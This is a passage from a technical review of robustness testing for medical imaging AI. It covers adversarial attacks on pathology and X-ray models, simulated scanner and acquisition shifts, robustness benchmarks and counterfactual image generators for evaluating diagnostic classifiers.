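Both studies used a network design from the mid-2010s, but newer models have the same weakness. In pathology, developers now often add a small classifier to a foundation model that has learned from millions of tissue images. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, searched for a single pattern that would disrupt one such model, UNI2-h, on any image. They optimised the pattern to change the model's internal summary of each image as much as possible, rather than to raise the loss for a particular diagnosis. The search took about 13 minutes on one graphics card and used 900 images. When the pattern was added to new images, a classifier of nine tissue types got 12.27 per cent of them right, about what guessing would achieve.

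The same pattern lowered the accuracy of two foundation models that were not used to find it. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.23 to 25.52 per cent, and Prov-GigaPath's fell from 96.42 to 48.69 per cent. The budget was 20 grey levels out of 255, far more than Ma and colleagues needed. But random noise within the same budget had a negligible effect on every model tested, as expected from the linear example.

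Models that answer written questions about medical images have the same problem. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned models did well on unaltered images from eight kinds of imaging, but their overall accuracy fell to roughly 25 to 26 per cent under PGD. Models given adversarial training, which uses attacked images paired with the correct answers, kept most of their performance. Versions that reasoned in writing before answering also withstood the attack better than versions that answered directly.

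Adversarial training helped much less in a study of chest X-rays. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) attacked an EfficientNet model that detected several diseases at once. PGD lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.80 to 0.50. Adding a stock of attacked images to the training set, even as a large share of it, raised the ROC-AUC only to 0.60. A model retrained this way may still have weak points that no image in the stock exploits.

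Pal and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the X-ray through a text prompt instead of editing its pixels directly. An image generator adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it, guided by a short prompt. One word of the prompt is a placeholder with no fixed meaning, and the attack adjusts the encoding of the text until the regenerated X-ray fools the classifier. This reduced performance more than FGSM, PGD or a third pixel attack on all the networks tested. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it lowered one network's ROC-AUC from 0.79 to 0.39, compared with 0.45 for PGD. Its images were also more similar to the originals by three standard measures.

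Some of the changed predictions may be correct, because the generator may have changed the disease visible in the image. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of the regenerated images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8 per cent in the test with several diseases. This was only an initial assessment, and the study's authors want several radiologists to repeat it. Even a plausible image may not be one that an X-ray machine could have taken of that patient.

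### Searches limited to what a machine can do

A tester can keep the search but restrict what it may alter. Instead of moving pixels one by one, it adjusts a few settings c of a physical process, and the process T changes the image:

maximise ℓ(f(T(x, c)), y) over all c within a stated range

The tester can backpropagate the gradient through T to the settings, so the methods already described still work. With only one or two settings, the tester can instead try a fine grid of values, which is simpler and finds the true worst case much more reliably.

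MRI scans are often lighter on one side than on the other, a smooth unevenness that radiologists call a bias field. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) describes a method that simulates a bias field by placing a coarse grid of control points on the image, fitting a smooth surface through them and multiplying the image by the result. The method moves the control points to make the model's outline of an organ differ as much as possible from its outline on the unaltered scan, so it doesn't need a correct outline for comparison. In the later version, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), the grid holds logarithms of brightness, so setting every point to zero leaves the image unchanged. A separate limit caps the strength of the field. Both papers use the method to produce harder training images.

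In the linear example, such a restriction reduces how far the search can move the score. If the image is divided into 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, with positive and negative weights scattered at random, and all the pixels in a block must change together, most of the weights within a block cancel. The worst pattern then moves the score by about 0.10, one-twentieth of the 1.97 possible when each pixel can change independently.

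In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained three networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, each about 88 or 89 per cent accurate, and searched for smooth brightness fields that would make the networks fail. They compared these fields with pixel attacks, including FGSM and the basic iterative method, a repeated version of FGSM.

| Attack success with access to the weights (%) | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | MobileNet |
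|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, repeated steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pixels, one step | 67.8 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| Smooth brightness field | 38.7 | 34.5 | 33.5 |

Compared with the repeated search, requiring a smooth field removed roughly two-thirds of the successes. The size of this difference is uncertain because the two attacks had different limits. The repeated search could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the grey scale, whereas the smooth field had penalties on its shape instead of a fixed cap. The field's formula also allowed local distortions, so some fields may have been more irregular than any X-ray machine would produce. When Tian and colleagues left the simplest terms out of the formula, success on ResNet50 fell from 38 to 19 per cent, although this also gave the search fewer terms to adjust.

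The order reversed when images made to fool one network were tested on the others. The smooth fields fooled a different network in 6 to 20 per cent of cases, while the pixel attacks did so in at most 2.5 per cent. This matters for predicting drift because the changes a new machine introduces are not designed around a particular network. A weakness that several networks share is more likely to show up by accident than one that requires a pattern tailored to a single set of weights.

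For MRI, the restriction can apply earlier, before there is an image. A scanner records k-space data, which describe the image as a sum of waves. To save time, it may record only a fraction of these data and leave a network to reconstruct the rest. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, ran two searches on knee scans recorded at four and eight times the normal speed. They tested reduced versions of a simple network and a more elaborate one, and aimed the searches at regions where radiologists had marked an abnormality.

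One search added noise to the k-space data, with a Euclidean norm of at most 2.5 per cent of each receiver coil's signal, which is similar in scale to a scanner's ordinary thermal noise. The other rotated the knee by up to 5 degrees, trying every angle in steps of 0.1. Rotation reduced the quality of the reconstruction less than noise did. Morshuis and colleagues expected this, since the noise search can adjust every measurement and the rotation search only one angle. But at −4.9 degrees, a mildly sprained knee ligament looked so fuzzy that a reader might diagnose a tear. A considerable range of angles reduced quality in that example. The noise search could make the same injury look like an acute injury or an old tear, depending on the network.

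The rotation represents a patient who lies slightly turned throughout the scan. Movement during the scan is a different problem, because the scanner then records different parts of k-space with the head or knee in different positions. A search for the worst movement would have to choose a sequence of positions, within limits on how far and how fast a patient can move. Wang, Klug and colleagues' simulated head movements could serve as T in such a search, but the search would then leave out whatever the simulations omit.

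Worst-case changes to the scanner's own quantities are not necessarily realistic. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) searches for the most harmful errors in where the scanner samples k-space, but does not aim to simulate any specific malfunction exactly. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) found no conclusive evidence that learned reconstruction was more sensitive to worst-case changes than the classical methods it replaces.

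### Whether a model that fails is unsafe

Even if PGD finds a failing image one grey level away from nearly every image in a test set, the model may not be unsafe in practice. A hospital's scanner has no access to the model's weights and does not select changes that make the model fail. The changes it introduces are much closer to random noise than to PGD's changes, and random noise had almost no effect on Wang and colleagues' pathology models.

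Some people may have an interest in changing a model's output. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the need for it. A dishonest dermatologist could add an invisible pattern to borderline images, where a human reviewer would have trouble proving that the model was wrong. They mention a real dermatologist in Florida who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. They also imagine similar manipulation by a drug company whose trial depends on an automated measurement of tumours, and by an insurer that wants fewer patients to qualify for eye surgery. An adversarial pattern leaves the patient's identity intact, whereas a check against earlier images may catch a fraudster who submits somebody else's diseased image, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs identify their owners.

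These scenarios are hypothetical, and they require someone to tamper with the image before it reaches the model. They justify a security test for a model whose output releases money or determines treatment without an independent check. The best remedy may be outside the model. If the imaging device stores a digital fingerprint of each file when it takes the picture, any later change to the file can be detected. This would not detect a patch stuck to the camera's lens, because the patch is already in the picture when the fingerprint is made.

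Another answer to the objection, which does not assume an attacker, is that the worst case bounds the effect of every change within the budget. If no change of up to 1/255 per pixel can raise the loss above some level, then sensor noise, rounding and a very slight difference in exposure cannot do so either, provided that they stay within 1/255. As with any worst-case test, the tester does not need to know how often each change occurs, but this is an advantage only if the model passes. If it fails, the bound is high, and the damage in daily use could be anywhere below it. In the linear example, the bound is 1.97 and the typical effect of noise is 0.009.

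Even a pass is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a gradient search may miss the worst change. In the atelectasis results of Pal and colleagues, FGSM lowered the ROC-AUC of their ResNet from 0.756 to 0.733, while the supposedly stronger PGD lowered it only to 0.745. If both had the same budget, PGD missed harmful changes that FGSM found in a single step, and a tester who ran only PGD would have overestimated the network's robustness. A guaranteed bound requires either a mathematical proof for the specific network or a set of changes small enough to search exhaustively, such as the angles of the knee.

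Without medical evidence to the contrary, a classifier's failure under a pixel attack is a poor reason to expect it to fail on images from a new scanner. In Taori and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, robustness to adversarial attacks did not predict robustness to a natural shift. A link is still plausible. Pal and colleagues suggest that a classifier which changes its answer when a clinician would not may depend on fragile, non-clinical features of the image. If so, a change of scanner might disturb the same features. The smooth fields that carried over between networks fit this explanation.

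The bound applies only to changes within the budget, and much natural drift exceeds it. In the linear model with 55 per cent positive weights, a new detector that brightens every pixel by 20 grey levels moves the score by 3.9, twice the worst case for a budget of one grey level, even though nobody searched for a damaging change. Rotation can exceed the budget by even more. Turning a 224-pixel image by 5 degrees shifts points near its edge by about nine pixels, so a pixel at the border of a bone can go from nearly white to nearly black. A clinician would call this a small change, but it is very large in the maximum norm.

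Setting the budget in the units of the expected change, as Morshuis and colleagues did with degrees of rotation, is more informative than enlarging the pixel budget until it includes the new detector. At 20 grey levels, the pixel budget also includes every other pattern of that size, and the bound for the linear model rises to 39, which no useful model could satisfy. In the rotation test, the worst result up to 5 degrees bounds the harm for any patient who lies still within that range, but only on those scans and to within the spacing of the grid. It gives no bound for a patient who lies at 8 degrees or moves during the scan.

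## Simulated changes in image acquisition

A real change of scanner can ruin a model's results without anyone searching for a worst case. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms. They used 3,221 British screening cases from a Hologic scanner to set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then ran the network on cases from three other makes of scanner.

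ROC-AUC remained fairly stable on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

| Scanner | Country | Cases | Youden's index | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
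| GE Healthcare | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On the Giotto scanner, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.295, so at least one of them was below 65 per cent. The correction replaces each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on the Hologic scanner. It requires no diagnoses, and it cannot change ROC-AUC because it keeps the patients in the same order. Since it more than doubled the index, most of the loss came from scores that had moved relative to the threshold. On the Siemens and GE scanners, the model had mainly exchanged some sensitivity for specificity or the reverse, which hardly affects the index but changes how many cancers a screening programme misses.

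The Giotto images came from Hungary, so the patients, as well as the machine, may have contributed to the shift in scores. The correction doesn't settle this, because it would also repair a shift caused by different patients, provided that cancer was about equally common in both groups.

In the same paper, Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a manufacturer's software update by sharpening the Hologic images. The balance between sensitivity and specificity again changed abruptly, and because the patients were the same, only the sharpening could be responsible. But the researchers chose the strength of the sharpening themselves, and no manufacturer had issued that update. There are also few measured cases for comparison. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, wrote that no systematic study of scanner shift across types of image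 and diagnostic tasks was available.

### Building the change

The simplest simulations work on a finished image of any kind. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Noise adds a random number to each pixel. A contrast change moves every pixel towards or away from the image's mean brightness m:

x′ = m + c(x − m)

A value of c below 1 reduces the image's contrast. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Strong rounding removes fine detail and leaves visible edges between the blocks.

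For X-rays, a slightly more flexible version of the contrast change may imitate much of the difference between manufacturers. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) corrects such differences with a single tone curve, which maps each grey level to a new one across the whole image. Even a network with only seven convolution layers had more capacity than the task needed, and overfitted. The paper therefore questions whether correcting for a change of scanner requires much deeper models that process each pixel separately. If a tone curve can remove most of a difference between two machines, the reverse curve should simulate it reasonably well, although no tone curve can reproduce a difference in blur or noise.

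Other changes imitate faults specific to one kind of imaging. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 general perturbations with 28 that are specific to one of eight kinds of imaging. For CT, it simulates the streaks that metal implants cause, and cupping, in which the middle of a uniform object looks too dark because the object absorbs lower-energy X-rays first. For MRI, it simulates bias fields and ghosting, the faint displaced copies that appear when a patient breathes or moves rhythmically. For pathology slides, it shifts the hue, saturation and brightness of the stain.

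Recolouring a whole slide only approximates staining differences between laboratories, because a laboratory that uses more of the pink dye does not necessarily use more of the purple one. A tester can get closer by estimating how much of each dye every pixel contains and changing the two amounts separately. Testers can also use generative models, which can learn how a scanner's images look from examples, without a description of the scanner's physics.

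### Noise in the picture and noise in the measurement

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and counts the photons that arrive. If N₀ photons set out along a line and the tissue on that line has a total attenuation p, the expected number of arrivals is

N = N₀e⁻ᵖ

The actual photon count varies around its expected value N with a standard deviation of √N. The scanner's software takes the logarithm of the count to recover p, the total attenuation along the path, so p has an error of about 1/√N. The error is 0.01 along a path through a thin part of the body, where 10,000 photons arrive, and 0.1 along a path through both shoulders, where only 100 arrive. Halving the dose halves both counts and raises both errors by about 41 per cent.

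Reconstruction then combines all the lines into an image. It spreads an error in one line along that line's whole length, so noise from the shoulders appears as streaks across the chest. It also makes neighbouring pixels vary together, and the resulting clumps can resemble small lesions.

Noise added to the finished image has neither property. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, apply this formula to head scans whose pixel values x run from 0 to 1:

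x′ = Poisson(λx)/λ

A smaller λ gives a noisier image. The noise in a pixel of brightness x has variance x/λ, so bright bone receives the most noise and black air receives none. In a real scan, a pixel's noise depends on everything the rays passing through it have crossed, and air is noisy too. Ghosal and colleagues state that λ is not a radiation dose and that their method leaves out reconstruction and the scanner's noise correlations.

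Simulating a lower dose properly requires adding noise to the raw photon counts and reconstructing the image with the scanner's software, but hospitals rarely keep the raw counts and manufacturers rarely share the software. Testers who instead add grain to the finished image may change it in the wrong direction, because modern reconstruction software suppresses noise and may make a real low-dose scan look unnaturally smooth.

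MRI noise also starts in the raw signal, which has two components. The image shows only their combined size, so independent noise n₁ and n₂ in the two components gives

x′ = √((x + n₁)² + n₂²)

This is called Rician noise. It makes bright tissue lighter or darker, but it can only brighten a black background. *CRS-Bench* uses this formula, although its images are skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, not MRI scans. To simulate ghosting, a tester who has only the finished image can convert it back into k-space, disturb some of the lines and reconstruct the image. This follows the physics more closely than pasting faint copies onto the picture, but the finished image lacks some of the data that the scanner's separate coils recorded.

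### Choosing the severity

Many testers apply simulated changes at fixed levels of severity. Islam and colleagues used six levels, and *CRS-Bench* uses three. Other researchers can easily repeat such a test, but the levels have no common unit. A level 2 blur may not be as serious as a level 2 change in contrast, and neither corresponds to a known difference between two imaging machines.

Cui and colleagues instead set the severity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares an altered image with the original in small windows. For matching windows x and y,

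SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Level 1 in *MedFM-Robust* covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98. The range for each further level is about 0.1 lower, and level 5 covers 0.50 to 0.59. For every perturbation, the program searches for a strength that produces a score within the level's range, though some perturbations never reach level 5.

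This puts all perturbations on the same scale, but the scale measures how closely the perturbed image resembles the original rather than how much harm the perturbation does. In a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of about 0.98, at the mild edge of level 1. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about 0.68, which is level 4. Yet in the linear model with 55 per cent positive weights, the brightening would move the score by 5.0 and the noise typically by only 0.22. A tester who matched the two by SSIM would use far more brightening than noise and might then conclude that brightness was the more dangerous fault.

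A tester can also base a perturbation's severity on measurements, by scanning the same object on the old and new machines and matching the differences in noise, sharpness and contrast. The object is usually a phantom, a manufactured test piece of known composition. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* describes a plan to image the same human breast tissue, outside the body, at different settings and to run published cancer-detection models on each version. Because only the settings differ, any change in a model's output comes from them.

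Measured severity is the best of these options for predicting the effect of one planned change, but it does not show how often a clinic will use each setting. A phantom also does not breathe or vary in size, and two machines with equal noise levels may produce different textures.

### Tests on X-rays and other images

Islam and colleagues tested four networks on chest X-rays perturbed in fixed steps of severity. They used 38,240 images from CheXpert, a large public collection, and then part of MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another institution. Performance changed steadily with severity. At a fixed threshold, the true and false positive rates fluctuated in similar ways on both collections, so the networks' reactions to the perturbations were not specific to one hospital's images. This does not show that the perturbations would have predicted the difference between the hospitals.

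The greater stability of transformers may instead come from pretraining. When Islam and colleagues trained a transformer without first training it on ImageNet photographs, it was much less robust. They also found that varying gamma, contrast and brightness during training made a convolutional network more robust to those changes. Their tests revealed differences between patient groups that an average over all patients would have hidden, including disparities for Black patients, who are under-represented in the data.

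In *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) test a model that estimates how mature a child's skeleton is from a hand X-ray. The model won a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America. The researchers rotated, flipped and inverted the X-rays in two public collections, changed their brightness and contrast, and lowered their resolution. One collection, the Digital Hand Atlas, recorded the children's real ages, so they could also check whether a child's development would be wrongly classed as normal, delayed or advanced. Development counted as normal if it was within two standard deviations of the standard for the child's age.

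According to Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*, the altered images led to clinically significant errors in 57 per cent of the model's interpretations of this collection. In the study, however, 57 per cent is the share of *transformations* that produced a statistically significant change in the proportion of such errors. Suppose a transformation caused ten new errors among the atlas's roughly 1,200 images and corrected none. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 trials, so the change would be statistically significant, but it would affect fewer than 1 per cent of the children.

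The correct figure still supports Santomartino and colleagues' call for physician oversight and control of image quality. The model performed well on the unaltered images in both collections, so ordinary external validation had missed its weakness. *Stress-Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the study, adds that carefully curated collections may make a model look more robust than it is. However, a sideways or inverted X-ray often results from an error in image handling rather than acquisition, and a hospital may be able to correct it before the image reaches the model.

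Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024) responded in *Iterations on a Classic* by training a new bone-age model on varied images. Its mean error was 5.6 months on test images altered in the same ways. This training is a useful fix for those faults, but the result is weak evidence about how the model would handle others, because it had already been trained on the kinds of alteration used in the test.

*MedFM-Robust* covers far more perturbations. Cui and colleagues took two models that outline organs or lesions and adapted them to several sets of images. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one divided by the total area the two cover. Models with all their weights retrained lost 0.025 IoU on average under perturbation. Models adapted with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of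 added weights, lost 0.048. The LoRA models had also been less accurate on the unaltered images.

The paper reports that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations for these models (60 per cent) were specific to medicine, and infers that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risks. But medical perturbations make up a larger share of the whole benchmark, 28 of 40 (70 per cent). The comparison is rough, since each set of images received only the perturbations that suited it. Results for individual sets are also mixed. For one fully retrained model, medical perturbations did slightly more harm than general ones on skin images (0.033 against 0.029) but much less on endoscopy images (0.023 against 0.042). Any such ranking is also subject to the weaknesses of SSIM as a scale.

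How far performance appears to fall depends on the measure as well as the perturbation. Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from Google, answered 67.0 per cent of questions about unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points under perturbation, while that of the medical model MedGemma fell by 3.1. BLEU scores for image captions barely changed for any model. BLEU counts the word sequences that a caption shares with a reference text, so the score would also change very little if "no fracture" became "a fracture". Stable scores are therefore poor evidence that the captions remained correct.

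### Simulated damage and a real change of institution

None of these results shows whether a model that withstands simulated image damage will also withstand a real change of data source. *CRS-Bench* comes closest because it tests both. It covers 15 encoders (networks that summarise images), each with a small classifier on top. The simulated changes are blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, Rician noise and cropping. For the real change, classifiers trained on CheXpert are tested on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR without retraining.

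A direct comparison would rank the encoders by their losses on damaged CheXpert images and again by their losses on MIMIC-CXR, then calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings. *CRS-Bench* reports two correlations that may look similar but measure different relationships.

The tau between the benchmark's overall rankings with and without the real shift is 0.962. The real shift could hardly have changed the overall ranking much, because it supplies one of three terms in the robustness score for only one of three data sets. Robustness is itself one of four qualities in the overall score, along with ROC-AUC, calibration and the ability to learn from few labelled images.

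The researchers also tested how well the overall score, calculated without MIMIC-CXR, predicted ROC-AUC on that dataset. The rank correlation was 0.529, compared with 0.864 for ordinary ROC-AUC on unaltered CheXpert images. The ordinary test was therefore the better guide for a buyer who wants the highest ROC-AUC at the next hospital. But the overall score combines simulated damage with other qualities and other kinds of image, so its weaker correlation can't be attributed to the simulations.

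It therefore remains unknown whether the two rankings match. The real move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR widened the gap between encoders trained on medical images and general ones. The medical encoders' average ROC-AUC fell from about 0.77 to 0.717, while that of the general encoders fell from about 0.71 to 0.540. Part of this gap may exist because two of the medical encoders, BioViL and CheXzero, were originally trained on MIMIC-CXR images. Medical training also did not guarantee good performance, as LLaVA-Med fell to 0.504, about the level of guessing.

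### A model that did better with noise

In the head CT study, simulated noise appeared to improve classification. Ghosal and colleagues tested an existing classifier that checks single scan slices for signs of stroke caused by a blocked artery. On an outside collection of 1,506 slices from 52 patients, its ROC-AUC was 0.468 without perturbation and between 0.638 and 0.750 with simulated noise. The researchers also tried removing the noise with a second network before classification.

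| ROC-AUC on outside data | λ = 1 (noisiest) | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 40 | No noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.638 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.468 |
| Noise removed first | 0.663 | 0.616 | 0.486 | 0.471 | 0.464 | 0.452 |

Ghosal and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that the classifier is highly sensitive to the brightness and preparation of its input, not as a benefit. The noise does not represent a lower dose, so the result does not support scanning patients with less radiation. The better ranking also made no practical difference at the threshold of 0.5, where the classifier flagged none of the 504 slices with visible stroke, with or without noise.

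One possible explanation is that the classifier was originally trained on noisy images, so clean ones differed from its training data. This fits the table, where ROC-AUC falls as λ rises from 5 to 40 and the images become cleaner, and where removing the noise mostly brings ROC-AUC back to about chance. Nobody can check this explanation because the records of the classifier's training no longer exist.

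The researchers also trained new classifiers on images with the same five levels of noise. On ten test patients from the collection used for training, the average ROC-AUC was 0.929 at the noisiest level and 0.923 at the mildest. Such stability is normally a good sign, but a calculation makes it look suspicious here. The researchers divided each slice by its brightest value, which is usually bone. Suppose bone measures 1,500 on the CT density scale and healthy brain 30, which gives brain a pixel value of 0.02. At λ = 1, about 2 per cent of brain pixels then turn white and the rest turn black. A healthy patch of 5,000 pixels would contain about 100 white ones, give or take 10. If an early stroke had darkened the patch by a tenth, it would contain about 90, a difference about the same size as the random variation.

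A stroke that faint would be very hard to detect, yet the classifiers ranked the slices almost as well as before. They may have relied on something else that remains visible despite the noise, such as the outline of the skull, which shows how high in the head the slice lies and so how likely it is to contain a stroke. The study did not test this, but a tester could check how well the position of a slice alone predicts its label.

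The rise on the outside data would also produce a misleading score on a benchmark that records only losses. *CRS-Bench* calculates robustness from the average and the worst fall in ROC-AUC under perturbation, and counts any improvement as a fall of zero. By that formula, the original head CT classifier would get a perfect robustness score of 1 on the outside data.

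## Generated images of the same patient under other conditions

A tester who blurs or brightens an image to imitate another scanner has to know or guess how the scanners differ, but a generative model can learn the difference from examples. Given a chest X-ray from one make of machine, it produces a counterfactual image, an estimate of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on another make. The patient's diagnosis still applies to the new image if the generator changed only what depends on the scanner.

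### From one scanner to another in three steps

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, showed how to do this with neural networks. They treat an image x as the output of a function with two inputs:

x = f(a, u)

Here a contains the recorded attributes that affect the image, such as the scanner and the patient's sex. Everything else that makes this image what it is, from the shape of the ribs to the grain of the noise, goes into u. The method then takes three steps:

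1. Infer u from the image and its recorded attributes.
2. Replace one attribute, such as the scanner.
3. Run f again with the new attribute and the same u.

In practice, an encoder network summarises the image as a short code z, and a decoder network predicts each pixel from the code and the attributes. The decoder's own pictures, μ(z, a), are often blurry, so the method uses only the difference between two of them. In the simplest version, the new image is

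x′ = x + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder predicts 0.60 for the old scanner and 0.54 for the new one. The new pixel is then 0.62 + 0.54 − 0.60 = 0.56. This keeps the 0.02 of brightness that the decoder missed, which may be part of a fine blood vessel. It also keeps the old scanner's noise, which may be wrong for the new one. If the decoder also predicts how much each pixel varies, the method can rescale the 0.02 to suit the new scanner.

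In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) replaced the single code with several layers of codes, which produces more detailed images. They also note that the first step may infer the wrong u, because several codes may explain the same image equally well.

### How a wrong causal graph misleads

The tester also has to decide what should stay the same, and records this decision in a causal graph, which has arrows from causes to effects. Changing an attribute should change its effects but not its causes. For example, staff may X-ray very ill patients at the bedside with a portable machine, so illness affects the choice of machine. An image regenerated for the portable machine should show the same patient, no sicker than before. A generator that has learned only that portable images and severe illness often occur together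 might add haze to healthy lungs, and the original label would then be wrong.

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, measured this kind of error on chest X-rays. In their causal graph, age affects pleural effusion, and both affect lung volume. When they changed only the effusion, a causal generator, which followed the direction of these effects, shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 3.8 years. A generator that used only which attributes were related, without the direction, shifted it by 9.7 years. When they changed lung volume, which should not affect effusion, even the causal generator altered the effusion in about 30 per cent of images.

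The arrows in a causal model help only if they are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues also generated coloured handwritten digits from known causes and then deliberately reversed the model's arrows. On each measure, the causal method then did as badly as the worse of two non-causal methods. Pawlowski and colleagues ran a similar test with digits whose brightness depended on stroke thickness. They thickened the strokes and compared the results with the true images. The average pixel error was 17.6 with the correct graph and 31.8 with a graph that left out the effect of thickness on brightness. With the faulty graph, the digits became thicker but not brighter, a mistake that could be detected only by comparing them with the true images.

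There is usually no true image of the patient under the other condition to compare with the generated one. The method also assumes that the records include every common cause of the attributes and the image. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) think that real data probably violate this assumption, and note that it cannot be tested directly with observational data.

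Even the attribute "scanner" can cover more than the machine. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, some images from one scanner have text printed on them. The generator in *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) removes this text when it converts an image to the other scanner, and adds text when it converts the other way. If a diagnostic model relies on the text, a tester will count the text's effect as part of the scanner's effect. This is reasonable for predicting the effect of changing scanners at the hospital that prints the text, but misleading for a hospital that uses the same machine without printing text.

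Testers can still check a generator for consistency with three measures from *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023). Composition measures whether the generator reproduces the image when no attribute changes. Reversibility measures whether switching the scanner and then switching it back restores the original image. Effectiveness measures whether the new image has the requested attribute, according to a separate classifier. A generator has to do well on all three. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returned the original image would score perfectly on composition and reversibility.

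Xing and colleagues found that the layered type of generator developed by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues was better than their own newer generator at adding or removing effusion, but worse at preserving the patient's recorded sex. It changed effusion successfully in 99.1 per cent of images, compared with 65.9 per cent for the newer generator. A classifier recognised the patient's recorded sex in 77.1 per cent of its images, compared with 96.8 per cent for the newer one.

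### Editing part of an X-ray with text

Microsoft's *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) specifies where the generator may change the image instead of using a causal graph. The team trained a diffusion model, the same kind of generator as in Pal and colleagues' text-prompt attack, on 487,680 chest X-rays with report text or lists of findings. A prompt guides the model as it removes noise, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", radiologists' wording for a normal film.

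The tester supplies two masks. Inside the edit mask, the program exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step the model estimates the noise once with the prompt (e₁) and once without it (e₀), and the program uses

e = e₀ + 15(e₁ − e₀)

After every step, the program restores the original image inside the keep mask. Elsewhere, the model may adjust the image without guidance from the prompt so that the edited region blends in.

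The masks are meant to prevent unwanted changes. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so the two often appear together, and a model prompted to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. Prompt-only editing also altered the letters that mark the left or right side of the film, reduced contrast and moved the lung borders. An earlier method with a single mask could leave a visible edge around the edited region.

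Pérez-García and colleagues measured how much editing moved the lung borders. They added fluid to images of healthy lungs and had a network outline the lungs. They then compared its outlines with the correct ones for the original images using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The score was 95.5 per cent on unedited images, 93.9 per cent after editing with RadEdit and about 80 per cent after prompt-only editing.

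They then tested diagnostic models they expected to rely on misleading features. In the COVID-19 test, all the infected patients in the training data came from one collection and all the others came from another. In the pneumothorax test, almost every training image with a drain also showed a pneumothorax. For comparison, they trained another model for each task on data chosen to weaken the misleading link.

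| Accuracy (%) | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, misleading training data | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, better training data | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax, misleading training data | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, better training data | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The edited COVID-19 images kept the features of the collection but no longer showed the disease, so the first model wrongly flagged about 94 per cent of them. The better-trained model did equally well on both sets, which is good evidence that editing faults did not cause the first model's poor performance. In the pneumothorax test, editing produced more than 600 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, whereas the real test set contained only 16.

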